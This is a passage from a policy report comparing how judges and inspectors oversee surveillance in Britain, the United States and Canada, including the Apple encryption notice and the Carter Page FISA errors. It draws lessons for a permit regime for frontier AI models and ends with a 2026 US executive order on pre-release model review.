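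Kind received his final refusal in November 2018 and went to court. In March 2021 two judges ruled that the Home Office had prejudged its review and should have told him the gist of MI5's concerns. Lord Justice Bean spoke of a "feeling of unease" that one of the agencies IPCO oversees had largely caused the rejection of IPCO's preferred candidate.

But Kind lost his other two arguments. The judges held that the refusal was not irrational and that his human rights did not entitle him to an appeal. They accepted that somebody had to decide who could see the agencies' secrets, and that MI5 could properly give advice. They also found too little evidence that concern for relations with MI5 had influenced the final decision. The ruling required a fairer procedure but left the same department in charge, with MI5 still advising it.

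MI5 had reason to worry, because Kind would have seen large amounts of the most sensitive material from all three agencies, and a single leak could have led to deaths. Some form of vetting is unavoidable, but applicants, unlike existing staff, had no right of appeal. Kind hoped for an independent appeals process for people joining oversight bodies, according to Computer Weekly's *Surveillance expert unfairly refused job in intelligence regulator after MI5 intervened* (2021). Liberty's *Mass surveillance and Snoopers' Charter* also calls for a right of appeal. An appeal panel that could see MI5's evidence, and included nobody from the Home Office or the agencies, would keep the security check while making it harder to exclude critics.

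There is much less evidence about staff who move between the agencies and IPCO. IPCO's accounts include the cost of secondments but not where the secondees come from. Former intelligence officers can be excellent inspectors because they know where to look, but they should not be the only inspectors. Publishing how many inspectors came from the bodies they inspect, and how many later went to work there, would be a cheap first step.

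An AI inspectorate would find it harder to appoint independent experts, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, often for pay that no public body could match. A long ban on returning to a developer would protect independence but put off many of the best recruits. Developers would also object to particular inspectors, perhaps for having worked for a competitor or campaigned against the company. The law could let a company raise such concerns with an independent panel, but the company should not advise in private on who gets the job.

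### Control of information

After the November 2023 inspection, the Foreign Secretary refused to give IPCO documents about overseas operations that would be unlawful without the Foreign Secretary's authorisation. No judge approves these authorisations, so inspection is the main independent check on them. The minister whose decisions IPCO was reviewing was therefore also deciding what it could read, and the refusal tested whether IPCO could insist on seeing documents a minister wanted to withhold.

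Leveson feared that accepting the refusal would set a disturbing precedent. After he used his power to compel disclosure and obtained the papers, the department promptly supplied other documents of the same type. Using the power therefore seems to have changed the department's practice as well as settling the dispute.

But IPCO could demand these documents only because it knew they existed, and its power to demand documents did not stop MI5 from giving false assurances about Agent X.

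Some information also reaches IPCO only because an agency volunteers it. Foreign intelligence services sometimes send GCHQ reports containing confidential conversations between lawyers and their clients. The law requires GCHQ to refer such material to a judge if it obtained the material under its own warrant, but not if a foreign service supplied it. GCHQ refers these reports voluntarily, and Leveson has asked the government to make this compulsory.

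Another power lets the agencies examine datasets that remain on someone else's computers. They understandably do not want the owner to see whom they searched for, so they may leave no record there for an inspector to check. An AI regulator should settle this kind of problem before it grants a permit, by requiring the developer to keep logs that its own staff cannot alter.

### Shared outlook

Shared outlook is the hardest route to test, because it can influence which questions inspectors think are worth asking without producing any document or decision that looks wrong. The law pushes IPCO some way towards the agencies' point of view, since inspectors must not unduly impede the agencies' work. Leveson regularly meets the heads of the agencies. In January 2025, a few months after his dispute with the Foreign Office over documents, he travelled to Japan at its request and discussed IPCO's work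 with ministers and legal experts. None of this is improper, but it means he partly represents the system he oversees.

A clearer example comes from the argument over notices that require technology companies to keep the ability to hand over data. IPCO, whose own judges approve such notices, said it was crude and wrong to call this ability a "backdoor". It said this while a company was challenging the government in court. IPCO was right that the authorities would still need separate permission to obtain any data, but it did not address critics' worry that the ability itself makes everyone's data less secure. Many readers would have taken IPCO's response for a government statement.

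On the other hand, IPCO has met Liberty, Privacy International and Reprieve, all of which campaign against some of the powers it oversees. Leveson argued that campaign groups should take part in a review of the rules on detainees held abroad. IPCO also published its complaints about GCHQ's missing devices, which a thoroughly captured overseer would probably have kept private.

Meetings with critics are still a poor substitute for employing some of them. A campaigner at a meeting can only ask about what is already public, whereas Kind could have read the files.

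### Judges are better protected than inspectors

IPCO does not look captured, but the British design protects its judges much better than its inspectors. The government cannot easily choose or dismiss the judges, and it needs their approvals. Ministers can change the Commissioner's functions by regulation, without a new Act, and section 239 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* exempts the judges' role in approving warrants from this power but does not exempt inspection. Ministers used regulations in 2020 and 2022 to give IPCO more to oversee, but a less friendly government could try to use them to take work away.

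Inspection is the more important half to protect, because inspectors reading internal documents learned more about MI5's failures than judges reading applications. An AI law could protect it by setting a minimum number of visits to each developer and letting the inspectorate put its budget request directly to Parliament. A levy on developers could fund the inspectorate, but one or two companies might then provide much of its budget, creating some of the same problems as developers paying their own auditors. Parliament should therefore set the levy by a formula, collect it through the tax authority and guarantee the inspectorate's income for several years, so that a company could not reduce that income by threatening to leave the country.

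## Apple's encryption order: the double lock applied to a company

The double lock also covers orders to companies. A technical capability notice requires a phone, internet or postal company to maintain the ability to help with future warrants. The Home Secretary has given one to Apple, which used to offer all British users of its iCloud storage service encryption that Apple itself could not undo. The dispute that followed is probably the best public evidence of how the double lock works when an order affects the design of a widely used product, as an order about an AI model would.

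### How a notice works

Part 9 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* sets the rules for these notices. A Secretary of State may give a notice only if the minister considers it necessary to make sure the company can help with warrants or requests for communications data, and considers its demands proportionate to the benefit. The notice can impose only the kinds of obligation already listed in government regulations. Under section 253, these can include changing a service's security and removing encryption that the company applied. The minister can give a notice to a foreign company and require it to act abroad.

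The minister must first consult the company and consider how many people use the service, whether the company could technically comply, what compliance would cost and how else the notice would affect the company. A Judicial Commissioner then reviews the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality, using the same test as for a warrant.

A company that objects can refer the notice back to the minister for review. The Technical Advisory Board, which is separate from IPCO's panel of technologists, examines the technical requirements and the cost to the company. A Judicial Commissioner considers whether the notice is proportionate. The review can take 180 days, according to the Home Office's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* (2025), and longer if the minister, the company and the commissioner all agree. The minister can then revoke the notice or, with the Investigatory Powers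 Commissioner's approval, change or confirm it.

| Stage | Who decides or advises | Does the company have a right to put its case? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the notice | Minister | Yes |
| Approval | Judicial Commissioner | No |
| Review | Technical Advisory Board and a Judicial Commissioner | Yes, to both |
| Approval after review | Investigatory Powers Commissioner | No |
| Legal challenge | Investigatory Powers Tribunal | Yes, except in closed hearings |

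During a review, the company need not comply with the parts of the order it disputes, but since 2024 it has not been allowed to change the service in ways that would make it less able to help with warrants.

The company and its staff must not tell anyone that the notice exists, or what it requires, without the minister's permission. The minister can ask a court to enforce this.

Notices used to have no expiry date. Since October 2024 they have lapsed after two years unless the minister renews them in the last 30 days with a commissioner's approval. If the minister adds requirements in the meantime, also with approval, the notice gets another two years. If the minister did this soon after giving the notice, it could last four years before it needed renewal.

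The government also gained a milder power in 2024. Without a judge's approval, a minister can order a company that has helped with warrants to give advance notice of specified changes to its services. An AI law could likewise let a regulator demand advance notice of large training runs without involving a judge, and require judicial approval only for decisions to permit those runs.

### What happened to Apple

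Apple's Advanced Data Protection is an optional setting for iCloud. It keeps the encryption keys on customers' devices, so Apple cannot read what customers store in iCloud even if it receives a warrant.

On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice in January. According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the newspaper described a demand for a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material, including that of customers outside Britain. Later in February Apple withdrew the setting in Britain, and customers there who had not already switched it on still cannot do so. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) suggests that Apple effectively complied by withdrawing it. The rule against changes during a review would not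 have stopped Apple, because the withdrawal made its customers' data easier to reach.

Apple also challenged the government in the Tribunal. The Home Office wanted to keep the case secret and asked the judges not to list the first hearing publicly. The judges refused, saying that a hearing nobody knew about would be "a truly extraordinary step", but they held it in private on 14 March and excluded the press and campaign groups. On 7 April they ruled that the public could know that Apple was suing the Home Secretary and that the case concerned technical capability notices. Only Apple and the Home Office received the full reasoning, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*.

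The American government objected strongly. President Trump said the demand was like something you hear about with China. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. The Financial Times reported on 1 October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* describes the new order as limited to British users. On 6 October the Tribunal, with both sides' agreement, dismissed Apple's claim because of a "change in circumstances". Apple brought a second claim in July 2026.

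On 19 November 2026 the Tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice. It has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and expects a full hearing in the first half of 2027. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges can decide two of Apple's five grounds of challenge entirely in public. One is whether the power covers interception outside Britain, and the other is whether ministers can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers.

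A Judicial Commissioner must have approved the January 2025 notice, because the law requires it. If the reports about its scope are right, the judge accepted that a worldwide capability was proportionate, and American pressure later stopped a demand that the judge had approved. This does not prove that the judge was wrong, since the American government may object to a proportionate measure. But many leading AI developers are also American, and a judge's approval might do little to protect a British permit decision from similar pressure.

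### Does the notice make everyone less secure?

The government argues, as IPCO does, that a notice gives nobody access to data without a separate warrant. A government spokesperson told Martin that Apple has helped investigators lawfully for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". The spokesperson added that elected governments and independent judges, not technology companies, should make decisions about public safety.

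Apple says that it has never built a backdoor or master key and never will. It argues, as do many security researchers, that a company cannot build a way in that only the right people can use. If Apple can unlock a customer's files for the British police, a hacker who breaks into Apple might be able to unlock them too. A foreign government could also order Apple to unlock them. Leigh Day, the law firm acting for the campaign groups, warned that hackers and oppressive governments could gain access to sensitive data. Gabbard, who was not an obvious ally of these groups, also wrote that the demand would create "a serious vulnerability for cyber exploitation by adversarial actors".

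Both sides could be right. A warrant controls what British officials may do with the capability, but it would not stop a thief from using it. The extra risk falls mainly on people who would have used the stronger setting, since Apple can already unlock much of what other customers store. The size of that risk depends on details of Apple's systems that very few people outside Apple know.

Some notices could be more dangerous than anything reported about Apple. Privacy International's *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* says a notice could make a company send false security updates. If customers learned of this, some would presumably stop installing updates, including the ones that fix real flaws.

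### Can a judge weigh this kind of risk?

Before approving an ordinary warrant, a judge weighs the intrusion on a few people against what investigators expect to learn about them. A notice exposes everyone who uses the service to a small risk. Suppose ten million people would have used the stronger encryption, and without it there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals the keys to all their data. That exposes an average of 100,000 people a year, although in practice most years would pass without a theft and a single theft would expose all ten million. If the chance is 0.01%, the average falls to 1,000. Whether the notice is proportionate could easily depend on which figure is right, and a judge has no past cases to estimate it from.

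The law gives only limited guidance on weighing the risk to users' security. Section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires ministers to consider matters such as the number of users and the effects on the company, but it does not explicitly list that risk. The list is not exhaustive, and the Act's general privacy duties do require ministers and judges to have regard to the security of telecoms systems. The Technical Advisory Board considers whether the company can comply and what it would cost, rather than how likely a theft becomes. IPCO's own panel could advise the judge on that likelihood, but nobody has published any advice the judge may have received about Apple.

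A judge reviewing a permit for an AI model would similarly have to weigh a small chance of disaster against ordinary benefits to millions of people. Since the judge would review only the regulator's reasons, the regulator would have to state its estimate of the risk and show how it reached that estimate. The judge could not check a decision that said only that the risk was "acceptable".

### Hearing the company

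The minister hears from the company before the judge approves the notice, but the judge does not have to. Unless the judge asks for more, he or she may know the company's objections only from the Home Office's summary. That is a weakness in a system where MI5 has left inconvenient facts out of its own dealings with judges. A company usually understands its product far better than the government does and, unlike a suspect, can be told about the application. An AI law could require the regulator to send the developer's objections to the judge in full.

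The litigation shows how much difference an opponent can make. The Home Office told the Tribunal that confirming the notice would damage national security. Judges must normally accept such an assessment unless it is irrational or otherwise legally flawed, a test about as deferential as the one for warrants. The Tribunal still rejected the government's position in both April 2025 and November 2026, after lawyers had argued against it.

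In the second case, the Home Office's witness said that ministers and officials had "consistently neither confirmed nor denied" the notice. But newspapers had quoted government sources confirming it, and the government had given Apple permission to brief the American Vice President and Attorney General. The Home Office said it had investigated the reports and found no government source, but gave no details. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes that the Home Office also produced no assessment of whether the April 2025 disclosures had done any harm. The judges found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised the briefings. They wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the notice, and that Google's chatbot would confirm it if asked.

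MI5's conduct in the Agent X case may have influenced this ruling. The Tribunal relied on the High Court's 2025 judgment in that case, which held that judges should respect the government's security assessments only if they can trust how officials prepared them. Mr Justice Chamberlain sat in both cases. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, write that this was the first time a court had publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

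Judges cannot be expected to be equally bold about encryption or AI. They could see for themselves that the official account was implausible because they know how newspapers and ministers behave, but they would need an expert to tell them that a claim about key storage, or about a model's ability to design a virus, was implausible.

### What secrecy does to expert advice

A general policy of neither confirming nor denying secrets makes sense. If the government denied false reports and stayed silent about true ones, people could infer from its silence that a report was true. Criminals might also avoid a service if they knew the police could read the data on it.

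These arguments are weaker for a notice that affects millions of people. Andrew Dwyer, an information security lecturer at Royal Holloway, argued that removing encryption from so many people differs from a live operation and should not have the same protection. Martin also cites a 2018 essay in which GCHQ technical officials argued that the details of any such scheme would probably come out anyway, and that criminals would not simply change services. In Apple's case, anyone could see that the encryption setting had disappeared.

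Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Apple would need the minister's permission even to ask an outside cryptographer about the notice. Other routes have not helped much:

- The Tribunal refused to let WhatsApp, which has extensive experience of encryption, take part in Apple's first case.
- The campaign groups asked to see the terms of any revised notice, and the Tribunal refused.
- Someone made a freedom-of-information request about the notice. In February 2026 ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) upheld the Home Office's refusal to say whether it held any information.

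Outside experts could discuss the notice only because somebody leaked it. They can debate the general idea but still cannot check the design, because its details remain secret.

The Tribunal has found some ways to reduce the problem. It can hear legal arguments in public on "assumed facts", treating the reported notice as real. That works well for a question such as whether the power extends abroad, but less well for a technical one, where the answer may depend on exactly what the company has to build. In September 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) held one part of the hearing in public, one without the campaign groups and one without Apple as well. Jason Beer, a barrister appointed by the Tribunal, presented the excluded parties' side in the parts they could not attend.

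An AI permit system could include a role like Beer's, but a lawyer alone could not check a safety test. The law could allow a small group of cleared outside experts, chosen by neither the developer nor the regulator, to see the papers. It could also require the regulator to announce each permit and publish its main conditions, withholding only dangerous technical details and genuine trade secrets. The Tribunal did something similar in November when it confirmed that there was a notice but did not release its contents.

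### Ordering and permitting

The notice to Apple requires the company to do something, whereas an AI permit would allow a developer to do something it already wants to do. Delay helps a company that disputes a notice, because it can carry on as before during the review. A developer waiting for a permit would press for a quick answer, because it could not start its training run or release its model until the permit was granted.

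Delay after approval could also be a serious problem. When the Tribunal hears the full case in 2027, at least two years will have passed since the first notice. Apple caused some of this delay by bringing its second claim about ten months after the reported replacement. But a court that slow would often rule on AI models that were already obsolete.

The judge in an AI case would also hear from fewer opponents. The government and Apple want opposite things, so each can point out the other's mistakes. A developer refused a permit would argue against the regulator just as hard, but if the regulator agreed to a dangerous release, both would tell the judge that it was safe. The second lock would matter most in those cases, so somebody like Beer would have to argue against every permit, even when it looked routine.

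Some AI orders would resemble Apple's notice more closely, such as an order that a developer keep the ability to shut down a model or preserve its logs for inspectors. The developer could respond as Apple did, by withdrawing the product from Britain. Apple's withdrawal gave investigators at least some of the access they wanted. But if a developer withdrew a dangerous model, people elsewhere could still use it to attack British hospitals or banks, and British inspectors might lose their access to the company.

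## Judicial approval of surveillance in the United States and Canada

In the United States and Canada, judges also approve surveillance after a minister or senior official has agreed to it. Both countries publish more than Britain does about how judges change agencies' requests. In 2025 America's surveillance court changed or refused, at least in part, 100 of 257 requests, whereas British commissioners refuse fewer than one in 500. Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, publishes his reasons and can approve part of a request. But American judges approved surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser four times on applications that contained serious errors.

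### How the American court works

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which decides whether the government may tap the phones or search the property of suspected spies and terrorists. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) describes how an application reaches a judge. An FBI agent sets out the evidence in a request, which several layers of FBI supervisors and lawyers must approve. A Justice Department lawyer then turns the request into an application. The FBI's director or deputy director certifies that ordinary investigation could not reasonably obtain the same intelligence, and the Attorney General or a senior deputy gives final approval before the application goes to the court.

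This resembles the first lock in Britain, but the judge's job is different. A British commissioner reviews whether the minister's conclusions were sound. The American judge decides directly whether there is probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis in the evidence, to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using, or about to use, the phone, account or building in question. An order against a US person, roughly a citizen or permanent resident, lasts up to 90 days before the government has to renew it.

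The hearing is *ex parte*, meaning that only the government takes part. The same is true of ordinary American search warrants, but a defendant can often challenge those later in a criminal trial. FISA orders have generally not faced such challenges. The judge has to rely on the government's declaration that its facts are right.

Since 2015 the court has been able to call on independent advisers called *amici curiae*. It must appoint one when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds that this would be inappropriate. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the court and its appeal court made seven appointments in 2024 and never found an appointment inappropriate. But the court received more than 350 applications that year, so in nearly all of them only the judge and the court's own staff questioned the government's case. An adviser appointed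 to argue a point of law is also unlikely to discover that the FBI has left out a fact.

### Counting changes instead of refusals

The government must normally send the court a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. If the judge objects, the government can revise the draft or drop it, so the final applications are mostly ones the court is already willing to grant. The court's statistics therefore start from the drafts. The Justice Department (2026) gives these figures for surveillance and searches in 2025.

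| Outcome | Proposed applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 157 | 61% |
| Granted with changes | 82 | 32% |
| Denied in part | 15 | 6% |
| Denied in full | 3 | 1% |
| **Total** | **257** | **100%** |

The department also keeps its own count, which covers only final applications. Of these, 250 asked for electronic surveillance. The court approved all 250, eight of them (3%) with changes. The judges can therefore appear to have intervened in 3% or 39% of cases in a single year, depending on whether the count starts with final applications or earlier.

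Denials are rare on either count, so, as in Britain, they reveal little about the judges' diligence. A change at least shows that the judge read the application and wanted something different. The court counts only substantive changes, such as when the judge shortens the surveillance, corrects the description of a target, tightens the privacy rules or makes the government report back. Approving some targets or methods but rejecting others counts as a partial denial. IPCO publishes no comparable figure.

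The American figures have weaknesses too. They leave out changes the government makes to its own application, such as adding evidence after a judge's question, so they may understate the court's influence. They also give an extra reporting requirement the same weight as a rewritten set of privacy rules. A high rate of changes could reflect thorough review by the judges, careless drafting by the government, or both.

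The share of applications that the court changes or denies has risen. In 2024 the court changed or partly denied 79 of the 307 surveillance and search applications it decided, or 26%, and denied none in full. The 2025 rate was one and a half times the 2024 rate, although the government submitted fewer applications. The reason for the increase is not clear from the published numbers.

The government sometimes tries again after a refusal. On 20 February 2025 the court refused a drug-trafficking certification, which is a request to approve a whole surveillance programme. It approved a new one on 9 April, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies. The refusal delayed the programme by about seven weeks. It is not among the three denials in the table, which cover individual surveillance and searches.

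### What the judges were not told about Carter Page

In 2016 the FBI was investigating possible links between Russia and Donald Trump's presidential campaign, and wanted to monitor Carter Page, a former campaign adviser. In August its lawyers considered probable cause a "close call". In September the investigators received reports from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, about Page's alleged dealings with Russian officials. Officials later said that these reports pushed the request "over the line". The court approved the first application and three renewals.

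In *DOJ OIG FISA Report*, Horowitz (2019) summarised for the Senate his review of the case. As the Justice Department's Inspector General, Michael Horowitz was an internal watchdog with access to the department's files. His team examined more than a million documents and held over 170 interviews. It found seven significant errors or omissions in the first application and 17 by the last renewal.

Two of the omissions would have mattered to almost any judge:

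- The applications relied entirely on Steele for the claim that Page was coordinating with Russia over the election. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI an account that raised serious doubts about the reports. The investigators did not tell the Justice Department, and none of the three renewals mentioned it.
- Page had been an approved contact of another American agency from 2008 to 2013 and had told it about his meetings with Russian intelligence officers. One of those contacts overlapped with facts the FBI was using against him. An employee of that agency thought he had been candid. All four applications left this out.

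The errors accumulated because agents kept repeating old claims as the evidence for them weakened. Renewals should be a judge's best chance to catch a mistake, since the agency knows more by then, but only if the agency tells the judge what it has learned.

Horowitz found no evidence that the case agents had intended to mislead anyone, but he did not get satisfactory explanations. He declined to guess whether an accurate application would have been rejected. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ watchdog finds ‘significant lapse’* notes that the Justice Department later treated at least some of the orders as invalid. As in MI5's data-storage case, everyone who signed had relied on the same incomplete account.

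### The audit of 29 other applications

The Page case might have been an exception, so Horowitz's office audited 29 other applications concerning US persons that the court had approved between the 2015 and 2019 fiscal years. According to WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI’s FISA Applications*, the applications came from both counterterrorism and counterintelligence cases.

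The FBI created a system for preventing such errors in 2001, after the court complained about mistakes in 75 applications. Under these "Woods Procedures", the agent must keep a file with a document to support every factual statement in the application, and a supervisor must check it. The auditors compared the applications with these files. The FBI could not find four of the files, and the auditors found apparent errors or unsupported facts in all 25 of the other applications.

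The Justice Department and the FBI then told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications and considered four of the errors material. The auditors found another 209 statements with no support in the file, although the FBI later found support for them elsewhere. Together, the two groups average about 14 problems per application. A wider inventory found at least 183 missing or incomplete files among more than 7,000 applications.

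Justice Department and FBI officials told the court that many of the 209 errors were typos or similarly small. The department and the FBI judged only four of the errors (2%) to be material, and the Inspector General made no judgement on this. The small share supports the officials' description, but if the four errors were in different applications, about one application in seven had a material error.

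The audit would have missed the worst kind of fault in the Page case. Comparing an application with its supporting file shows whether the evidence supports what the FBI wrote, but it cannot reveal a fact that the agent left out of both. To find such omissions, an auditor has to search the rest of the investigation's records, as Horowitz's team did for Page. The team reviewed a million documents for four applications, and no inspectorate could do that routinely. An inspectorate could do it for a few applications chosen at random, and agents would not know in advance which ones would be chosen.

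### What changed afterwards

The FBI's director ordered more than 40 corrective actions in December 2019, and the Justice Department planned to increase oversight posts by 50%, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ review finds ‘material errors or omissions’ in 2019 FISA applications*. Horowitz had recommended that agents list any information that tends to disprove their case or casts doubt on an informant. The 2021 audit made ten more recommendations. The FBI and the department accepted all ten, and new policies had already addressed five of them when the audit was published.

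Congress amended FISA in April 2024. *56 Key Reforms*, a summary of the House bill on the Celeste for Utah campaign website, lists several changes to the FISA court. Renewals would go back to the judge who heard the original application, who is better able to notice changes in the applicant's account. Applicants would have to swear to their facts. The court would also appoint a lawyer to look for weak evidence and other flaws in applications about US persons, and to recommend approval, denial or further questions.

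That lawyer would examine the facts of ordinary cases, which the *amici* do not. Changes and denials rose in 2025, the first full year after the law passed, as one would expect if such scrutiny worked. That is only one year of data, however, and the lawyers' recommendations are not on the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' list of what the court's annual statistics must include.

### The lapse of Section 702

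Section 702 of FISA gave judges a much less direct role. It let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a separate order for each target. Instead, the court reviewed the government's general rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data, usually once a year. Section 702 had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

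Congress had renewed Section 702 only until April 2026. Many members wanted agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications. The FBI made 7,413 such searches in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022. Without an agreement, Congress extended the law to 30 April, as Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026) reported, and then to 12 June, when it lapsed.

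The surveillance continued because the court had reportedly approved another year of it in March, and existing approvals remain valid until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the final date as 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need an individual order for each target, under the same probable-cause test it had to meet for Page. The lapse did not affect the court or its power to approve individual surveillance. In mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to revive Section 702 through the annual defence bill.

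### Canada's Intelligence Commissioner

Canada created the post of Intelligence Commissioner in 2019. By law, the commissioner must be a retired superior court judge and works part-time for a fixed term. Simon Noël, who spent 20 years on the Federal Court, has held the post since October 2022. He reviews authorisations for two agencies, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). Most of these authorisations cover a programme or type of activity rather than one suspect. A minister's authorisation lasts up to 12 months and takes effect only if the commissioner approves it, as the specialist blog Lux Ex Umbra (2026) explains.

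The minister, or sometimes the director of CSIS, must give written conclusions explaining why the activity meets the law's requirements. The commissioner decides whether these conclusions are reasonable, which in Canadian law means justified, transparent and intelligible. Like a British commissioner, he does not ask what he would have done in the minister's place. He must give written reasons, and his office publishes all his decisions with the secret parts removed.

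The Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026) includes results for the past five years.

| Year | Reviewed | Fully approved | Approved in part or with conditions | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 13 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 13 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 | 14 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **58** | **48** | **9** | **1** |

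The commissioner withheld full approval in ten of 58 cases, or 17%, but refused only one outright. Half of the ten came in 2023, Noël's first full year. The agencies may have learned what he expected, or he may have become easier to satisfy. In his 14 decisions of 2025, he still made 33 critical remarks about points that worried him but did not make the minister's conclusions unreasonable.

### The ninth class of crimes

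Decision CSIS-2025-01, the only partial approval of 2025, concerned crimes that CSIS officers and informants may commit, for example to keep their cover. The minister approved nine classes of these crimes. Noël approved the eight that matched classes from earlier years and refused the ninth, which was new.

Canadian law rules out some acts completely, including torture, detaining someone, causing bodily harm and obstructing justice. The minister had not explained how some acts that seemed to fall within the new class would stay within these limits. Noël held that it was not enough to repeat the Act's wording and say that the class excluded whatever the Act forbids. As an illustration, suppose a class allowed damage to property "except where the Act forbids it". The Act forbids serious damage to property if it endangers someone's safety, so an officer would have to work out whether he could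 cut the power to an occupied building.

The minister had also failed to consider how the new class might affect institutions such as universities, the press and trade unions. The minister had not addressed the papers' new legal theory that CSIS might be allowed to infringe constitutional rights if a court could later find the infringement justified. Noël said he expected CSIS to keep to its existing view that it may not infringe these rights at all, unless it made a detailed case for changing that view.

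Noël did defer to the minister on including some offences that were not yet in force. The minister had not explained why he could include them, but Noël thought it reasonable to do so because the offences were clearly defined and would foreseeably take effect.

He decided only that the minister had not justified the new class, not that it was too dangerous, so the minister could try again with better reasons. A judge applying a deferential test can therefore still provide a useful check by looking for gaps in the argument. It also helped that he could refuse one class and approve the rest. If he had been required to approve or refuse all nine together, refusing the new class would have stopped the eight established ones, and he might well have approved it.

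### How the agencies responded

Noël has also used the length of an approval to enforce candour. In 2024 CSIS asked to keep a foreign dataset for five years but did not give him information about an incident in which it had kept Canadians' data for too long, so he approved only one year. When CSIS applied to renew in 2025, it answered his concerns and he approved the renewal. A shorter approval is easier to use as a threat than refusal, because the agency can keep working but has to apply again sooner.

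Some of the commissioner's remarks have changed what ministers read. CSE used to tell its minister that it "may" pick up Canadians' information by accident, and it now says it "will". CSIS has supplied its internal procedures for approving acts that would otherwise be crimes. These examples come from the commissioner's own report, and he has an interest in showing that he matters, but anyone can check them against the published decisions.

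The Canadian Intelligence Commissioner's system has weaknesses similar to Britain's. Nobody argues against the application, and the agencies decide what extra information would be useful to him. He gets the papers the minister saw, except Cabinet confidences (the secret records of ministers' collective discussions), and he has complained that he cannot fully assess a decision that relies on them. Between 2020 and 2023, CSE shared some information with foreign partners without first removing details about Canadians, and he learned of this because CSE reported it.

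Canada's Intelligence Commissioner has more time to read each case than his British counterparts. His office had the equivalent of 4.5 full-time staff for reviews in 2024–25, and he makes 13 or 14 decisions a year. British commissioners have roughly an hour for each decision. Some of Canada's closer scrutiny may come from its small number of cases, and a permit system for frontier AI would probably have few cases too.

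### Which features make a difference

| | United Kingdom | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge decides | Whether the minister's conclusions were sound | Whether there is probable cause | Whether the minister's conclusions are reasonable |
| Who speaks against the application | Normally nobody | An independent adviser in a few cases | Nobody |
| Are reasons published? | Rarely | Some opinions, often months later | Yes, for every decision |
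| Can the judge approve part of it? | Usually by asking the applicant to revise it | Yes | Yes |
| Who audits the facts? | IPCO's inspectors | The FBI and Justice Department, and sometimes the Inspector General | A separate review agency, after the event |

The evidence is strongest for checking the facts against an agency's own records. Horowitz's auditors found problems in all 29 cases they examined, after supervisors, lawyers and judges had approved every one. The sample was small and most of the errors were minor, but the earlier checks were almost certainly missing things. Britain's record with MI5 supports the same conclusion.

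The case for partial approval is weaker but still fairly good. Judges in the United States and Canada, which both use it, intervene far more often than British judges appear to. The comparison is rough, because Canadian decisions cover whole programmes, most American ones cover particular targets, and British commissioners may narrow warrants through queries that IPCO does not describe. No country has introduced partial approval without other changes and measured the effect.

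Published reasons seem to have led Canadian agencies to explain themselves better, and they let outsiders see what the judge objected to. But they cannot reveal facts the judge never learned. The American court also publishes some of its opinions, and the FBI still left out the doubts about Steele.

The evidence for independent advisers is the most limited. The court appoints few of them, and its statistics do not record whether they changed a decision. They probably help with difficult legal questions, as opponents did in the Apple litigation, but they would have had little chance of finding out what the FBI knew about Page.

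## The US government's review of AI models before release in 2026

American judges approve wiretaps, but no judge had to approve the executive branch's decisions about AI models in 2026. In June alone, President Trump ordered officials to set up a review of the most advanced models, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off two such models, and OpenAI restricted another at the government's request.

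### The June executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, requires officials to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials before deciding which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

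The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer that joined would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government would help choose those partners. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, although people often describe this as a 30-day review before public release. The order sets no limit on the time between the release to partners and the public release.

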